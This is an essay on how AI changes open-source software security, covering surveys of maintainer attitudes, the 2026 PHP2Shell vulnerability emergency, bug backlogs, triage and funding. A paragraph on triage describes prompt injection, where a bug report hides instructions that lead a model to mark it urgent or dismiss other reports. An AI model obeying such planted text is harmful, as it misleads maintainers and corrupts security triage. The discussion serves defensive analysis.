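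A user who wants only working software may still object to the training data, and better models wouldn't change their mind. This user doesn't program or review code and has no status in any project to defend, so Orchard's scheme would place them with the make-it-go people and predict that they welcome AI. Because they object instead, the premise that a single difference explains the split fails here.

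Such a user may still install the new version of rsync because the old one has known vulnerabilities. Glyph describes programmers in the same position, who hate what AI is doing to their industry but use it every day. This is the best evidence for a conflict within people. It is much stronger than Stenberg's mixed reactions because the same person approves and disapproves of the same act. But the conflict is between need and principle, and has little to do with craft.

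### What a survey would have to measure

Asking people whether they like AI can't separate these explanations, or even establish whether the two wolves are opposing camps or conflicting motives within each person. Suppose 100 maintainers each judge an AI-written bug report and an AI-written patch. If there are two camps, 50 people might accept both and 50 reject both. If everyone has the same mixed feelings, all 100 might accept the report and reject the patch. Either way, the maintainers accept 100 of the 200 items, and opinion looks evenly divided. A survey has to ask each person about several uses of AI and publish how often each combination of answers occurs.

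It should also find out what would change people's minds, because the explanations differ most clearly there:

| Explanation | A change that should reduce the objection |
|---|---|
| Love of the craft | People write the code, and AI does other work |
| Identity and standing | The project gives credit for judgment and review as well as code |
| Training data | The model learned only from code whose authors agreed |
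| Distrust of AI companies | The project runs an open model on its own machines |
| Cost of review | A trusted person has already checked the change |
| Experience with weak models | The objector spends a week with a current one |

Researchers could test most of these explanations by showing maintainers descriptions of the same pull request with one detail varied at random. Some might read that the model came from OpenAI, and others that the project ran an open model itself. If many more people accepted the change in the second version, distrust of the company would be a real cause and not just a reason people give when asked. To test the explanation in the last row, researchers could give randomly chosen sceptics a current model and some help using it, then ask everyone again a few months later.

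Respondents would also have to report whether they maintain a project or only use it, how many hours a week they spend reviewing strangers' work, who pays them and which model they last tried. To test Orchard's claim that the divide is old, the researchers would need statements people made before LLMs could program, such as answers to earlier surveys about why they contribute to open source. Finally, they would have to look for people who have already left. A survey of current maintainers would miss those who quit because of AI, and the ones who remain would seem more tolerant than the community used to be.

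## What open source may become when AI writes and checks code

Bennett's second question in the show notes was what the future of open source looks like in the age of AI. Seven weeks after he published the interview, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, rushed out fixes for two flaws that researchers had learned to exploit with AI's help. The emergency is a good test of forecasts about open source because most of the web turned out to depend on how quickly a handful of people could repair old code.

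### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP that looked worrying, but nobody could exploit them, so the project left them unfixed. In 2026, the security firm Calif, a partner in Patch the Planet, used AI to help build working exploits. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the two flaws had been in the code for more than a decade.

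One flaw involves PHP's limit on how much memory a request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). An attacker could use this to run code on the server without a password. On one common set-up, the attack worked before any of the website's own code ran, so its developers could not have guarded against it in that code.

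Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which pays for some of the work on the language. The fixes stayed secret for months while the largest web hosts got them first. The foundation attributes some of the delay to decisions by consensus and a shortage of specialists, which slowed work on one of the flaws for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

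The public release was due on Thursday 22 October. On the Tuesday, someone posted anonymously about the flaws on Hacker News. The post soon came down, but screenshots had already spread. A picture of Calif's exploit tool, PHP2Shell, also leaked, and the security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the bugs were real. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says PHP moved the release forward by a day because several people had chosen not to wait. The rumours were right about the danger, but the people spreading them gave bad advice. They kept recommending one configuration setting and never mentioned the stopgap that would have helped.

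PHP published the new versions on Wednesday at 13:40 UTC. Many servers get PHP as a ready-made package, and a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages after the date changed, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes server operators who had to find out that day whether any of their machines used PHP, then find the right package and check that the fix was in place.

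Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after it. Attempts don't always succeed, though, and on 30 October Whittaker wrote that the first wave of mass hacks he and others had expected had not come. He credits this partly to the months of private patching and partly to how hard the bugs were to exploit. It's impossible to say how much each helped, and careful intruders can stay hidden for months.

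Two days after the release, details of another flaw that let attackers run code became public. PHP did not announce the fix until November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That month's updates repaired seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The rush probably doesn't explain the incomplete fix, because the team had been working on the problem for months and lost only one day to the leak.

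The time between finding a flaw and installing its fix divides into stages:

| Stage | Time it took |
|---|---|
| From finding the bugs to a working exploit | About two years |
| From the private report to the public fix | Months |
| From the first recorded attack to the public fix | Four days |
| From the leak to the public fix | One day |
| From the public fix to its installation everywhere | Unfinished nine days later |

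AI helped end the first stage. The others depended on how people make decisions, build packages and maintain servers. If AI keeps making exploits quicker to write, the later stages will make up more of the total time, and attackers will have more of that time to work in.

The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy expects secrecy to protect projects less and less. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article in which he argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. One such clue is a fix that is on the main branch but missing from a release. Bressers says these fixes used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

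Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster. This would shorten the stages a project controls, but it can't make anyone install the fix. PHP repaired four version lines, 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run older ones. Unless somebody else backports the fix, their owners have to move to a newer line first and find out what breaks. Even well-run services fall behind. In early November, GitHub's public macOS machines, which build and test other people's software, still accepted certificates from a compromised issuer. The package manager Homebrew had shipped corrected versions of the affected programs, but Nesbitt (2026) explains in *This Week in Package Management* that GitHub had switched off Homebrew's updates on those machines.

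### Will the supply of bugs run out?

If AI could find every serious bug in old code, maintainers would have a few terrible years and then some peace. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), a podcast recorded before the PHP emergency, one speaker roughly estimates how long this would take for Google's Chrome browser. Chrome has about 20 million lines of C++, so one serious bug per thousand lines would mean 20,000 bugs. If AI found ten a day, the work would take between three and ten years.

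That estimate assumes nobody adds any bugs in the meantime. Suppose new code has one serious bug per thousand lines too, and the team fixes ten a day, or 3,650 a year:

| New code per year | New bugs per year | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.5 years |
| 1 million lines | 1,000 | 7.5 years |
| 2 million lines | 2,000 | 12 years |
| 4 million lines | 4,000 | Never |

The amounts of new code are invented, but they show why people can look at the same large number of bug reports and disagree about the future. Someone who thinks mainly of old code expects fewer bugs to remain each day, while someone who thinks of AI writing four times as much code as people used to write expects more.

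Michał Zalewski, the podcast's guest, wrote American Fuzzy Lop, the best-known fuzzer. He thinks the technology is real and impressive but doesn't expect an endless supply of serious bugs in a program like OpenSSH, which people use to log in to other computers securely. He says AI finds a respectable number of new bugs in software that was already in a bad state. Another part of the discussion gives the example of BoringSSL, Google's encryption library. AI searches found no severe memory errors in it but many in similar libraries.

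Firefox may be another sign that the best-defended programs have a limited supply of usable bugs. OpenAI says most of the teams that planned to attack it at a contest in Berlin withdrew after Mozilla fixed a single flaw. If usable bugs were plentiful, most teams should have had a different one. But they may have withdrawn for other reasons, and a contest requires an attack that works reliably on a particular day, which is much harder than finding a bug.

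A single scan that finds little is poor evidence that a program is free of vulnerabilities. In the spring, sceptics emphasised that Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, had found only one low-severity bug in curl. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the result real but not decisive, because Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks had reported the opposite pattern in their own code. Later events support that caution, since curl's maintainers confirmed many more vulnerabilities that year, including a serious one that Anthropic's scanner found.

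One of the podcast's hosts disagreed with Zalewski about what remains to be found, because counting bugs of known kinds misses the possibility of a new kind. The host recalled the discovery of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. The host's first attempt at this, on their first commercial security test, logged them in. Within a few months, systems that had been hard to break into became easy to break into. The host doesn't expect anyone to ask a model for a new kind of bug and get one, but many more people can now investigate an odd suspicion that used to require weeks of study.

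Zalewski replied that the public findings so far were of familiar kinds, and that defenders can use the same tools to remove a new kind once it is known. PHP2Shell came four months later and gives some support to both sides. Its bugs were memory errors, which are a very familiar kind. But people had noticed problems in this code in 2024 and judged them unexploitable, so a count of PHP's dangerous bugs made that year would have missed them. Old projects have reports that maintainers closed for the same reason, and maintainers may have to reopen some of them as models improve.

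It is less clear how many flaws AI adds. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) draws on a Linux Foundation report which found that AI coding tools increase both security debt, meaning known but unfixed weaknesses, and the work of keeping components up to date. The concern is the amount of code as much as its quality. A program that a model wrote in an afternoon may use thirty packages, and someone has to update all of them for as long as anyone runs it.

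Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 bugs in October 2026, a record according to the podcast news in *Build Your Own Apps with AI* (Parker, 2026). A record like this could occur whether AI is clearing a backlog of old bugs or creating a new one. The age of the bugs is more informative. Those that made news in 2026 were mostly old. PHP's had been there for more than a decade, and one failure in rsync went back to an error from 2007. So far, AI seems mainly to be clearing old bugs. But there was far more old code to search, and bugs in code from 2026 have had little time to come to light.

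The best reason for optimism is that a project can search a change for bugs before releasing it. Bugs that maintainers catch then never reach users, however good the attackers' models are. Some projects can go further and make a whole kind of bug impossible. The podcast's example is cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser through somebody else's website. It was once very common, but Google changed how its programmers build pages, and such bugs are now very hard to find on google.com. Changes like these take far more work than fixing individual bugs, and a maintainer with a hundred reports waiting will have trouble finding the time.

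### Who will do the maintaining?

Michael Winser, who helps run the security fund Alpha-Omega, wants maintainers to have AI tools that they control. He argues on OpenSSF's podcast that strangers send reports because there is something left to find. He says that if maintainers ran the tools first, with instructions from security experts, the strangers would find nothing and stop. He admits that this is "not zero work".

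A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft gives an idea of how much work it takes to sort AI findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the two companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or trivial bugs rather than mistakes, but a maintainer running the same tools alone would still have to do that sorting or trust another model to do it.

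Winser is wary of leaving triage to a model because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. An attacker could write a report that gets the model to mark it as urgent or to dismiss someone else's. Pennarun's idea of having AI review every submission before the maintainer sees it has the same weakness. Such review may still be worth doing for ordinary changes, where the worst result is a good patch sent back by mistake. It is riskier if the model can also approve code.

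PHP's security team keeps people in charge of this step. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce it. The team is a small group of volunteers and paid PHP Foundation developers. This protects PHP from a manipulated model, but the number of reports the team can handle depends on its size.

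The obvious alternative is paying for more people. Alpha-Omega funds security engineers who work inside a programming language's community, at first for Node, the system that runs JavaScript on servers, and later for Python, Ruby, Rust and others. Winser says these grants are among the fund's most expensive and calls the results "spectacular". He also says the fund judges its impact by anecdote, so his praise is the opinion of someone who chose the grants. Still, the reasoning behind them is sound, because improving security across a whole language takes months of persuasion, and a volunteer with three hours a week will always have something more urgent to do.

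The PHP emergency is stronger evidence that open source projects need paid staff than that they need better tools. The project already had the reports and working exploits, but it lacked specialists and a quick way to make decisions. An AI agent might have drafted the patch sooner, but the group would still have had to reach consensus on it. The foundation has since said it is changing how it makes security decisions.

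Users may also stop contributing and write what they need themselves. Parker tells listeners who know nothing about programming that they can now build their own apps, and mentions someone who has used AI to make replacements for Adobe's and Microsoft's suites. On Pennarun's panel, published on apenwarr.ca, a speaker describes new projects that appear overnight because somebody thought they would be cool.

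Other users have AI modify an existing program, and its maintainers might prefer them to keep their patches to themselves. A private change takes none of a maintainer's time, and its author gets exactly the feature they wanted. But each time the original project publishes a security fix, the user has to add it to their copy and check that their change still works. An agent could do most of this, if the user remembers to ask. Otherwise the program keeps working while unfixed vulnerabilities accumulate. A company scanning for a vulnerable version may also not recognise the altered copy.

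If many users did this, the original projects would lose future maintainers as well as code. Most maintainers began as users who wanted one thing fixed, and learned how a project works from the people who reviewed their first attempts. In the Debian debate, Matthias Geiger worried that newcomers who depend on an LLM don't learn enough to replace their reviewers. Companies have the same problem with junior staff. OpenSSF's *Balancing AI and Software Security with Mark Russinovich* (2026), an interview with the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, includes "software engineering unlearning" and the sustainability of open source among its subjects.

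Forks can work well when people organise around them. Puppet is a tool that companies use to set up and manage large numbers of servers. Its open-source version no longer gets updates, including security fixes, but the volunteer community Vox Pupuli maintains a fork, OpenVox. In November, Nesbitt reported that the group had fixed three critical vulnerabilities that affected every known version of Puppet. One made a server accept a certificate for evil.target.example.com as if it belonged to target.example.com. Anyone who stayed with the open-source original still has these vulnerabilities.

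AI could have written much of the code for such a fork. But the outside researcher who found the flaws needed someone to report them to in confidence, and users needed to trust that the new versions were safe to install. OpenVox had a group that people already knew. The rsync fork that began by changing the introductory text had no such group, and a better model wouldn't have given it one.

### Who pays, and who gets the fixes first?

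Alpha-Omega began with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. It spent nearly $6 million in 2025, on 14 projects and 60 audits, and has no full-time employees. Winser told OpenSSF's podcast that even a billion dollars wouldn't pay for all the security work open source needs, and would bring so much administration that the fund would stop working well. He would rather fund the start of the work and have each community continue it on its own. Some grants may well do this, for example by adding security tests that every later change has to pass. The approach seems harder to apply to triage, which has to be done every week indefinitely.

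Winser has worked out the economics of package registries in more detail. A program written by one person and used by a million costs almost nothing per user. But a registry such as npm costs more to run as it gains users, because it has more downloads to serve, more packages to store and more malware to look for. Meanwhile, its income comes from donations that stay flat or fall. Winser estimates that registries would raise $100 million a year if every company with over $1 billion in revenue that makes real use of them paid $10,000 a year. That is about $10 million for each registry, roughly what he thinks each one needs.

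His figures work out to about 10,000 paying companies, which together would pay nearly 28 times as much per year as the Open Source Pledge has raised. The price is trivial for a company of that size, but companies have never had to pay, and each can still wait for the others to do it. Registries could at least refuse service to a company that doesn't pay, which the maintainer of a freely licensed library can't do.

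PHP had no such leverage. Whittaker points to a Reuters interview in which the foundation's director says it has one full-time staff member. Reports were rising, the number of contributors was about the same, and large technology companies weren't paying their share. Several of the companies that depend on PHP probably lost more in staff time on 21 October than they had ever given the foundation. The emergency will have done some good if that loss persuades them to pay, but curl's July pause, which also showed users what they depended on, brought in no new customers.

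AI companies can offer early access to a model as well as money. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos on their code before the public could. Winser would like 10,000 open-source projects to get similar early access, so they can fix the newest bugs before attackers have the same model. He also wants 100,000 maintainers to start learning about the tools, and said he would be pretty happy to reach even 20% of these goals by the end of 2026. For comparison, Patch the Planet had reached 72 codebases by November.

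The head start matters less if other models can find the same bugs. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum discusses research by Aisle, which has sent curl many good reports, in which cheaper models identified bugs that Mythos had found. Recognising a bug in a piece of code is easier than finding it unaided in a large program, so Mythos may still have had a real lead. Either way, early access would only add to the backlog of a maintainer who already has a hundred unread reports, so it helps only projects with somebody free to use it.

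Who benefits from early access also depends on whether companies report the flaws the model finds. A company that discovers a flaw in an open-source library can patch its own copy and tell nobody, which protects its customers but leaves everyone else exposed. Reporting the flaw to the original project helps protect all its users, but it adds to the maintainer's queue unless the report includes a good patch. A funder who cares about the public could require companies with early access to report the flaws they find and to provide either a fix or the money for one.

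Once a project has a fix, it has to decide whom to tell first. PHP chose the largest hosts, which protected many websites quickly. Each additional organisation that knows makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 10 organisations, about 39% with 50, and 87% with 200. So a project can't include many small hosts without putting everyone at risk.

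This favours big companies, including some that pay nothing towards the software. PHP had good reasons for its choice, and a fairer list might have caused more break-ins. But people who run their own small servers found out from screenshots, at the same time as the attackers, and then had to wait a day for the patch.
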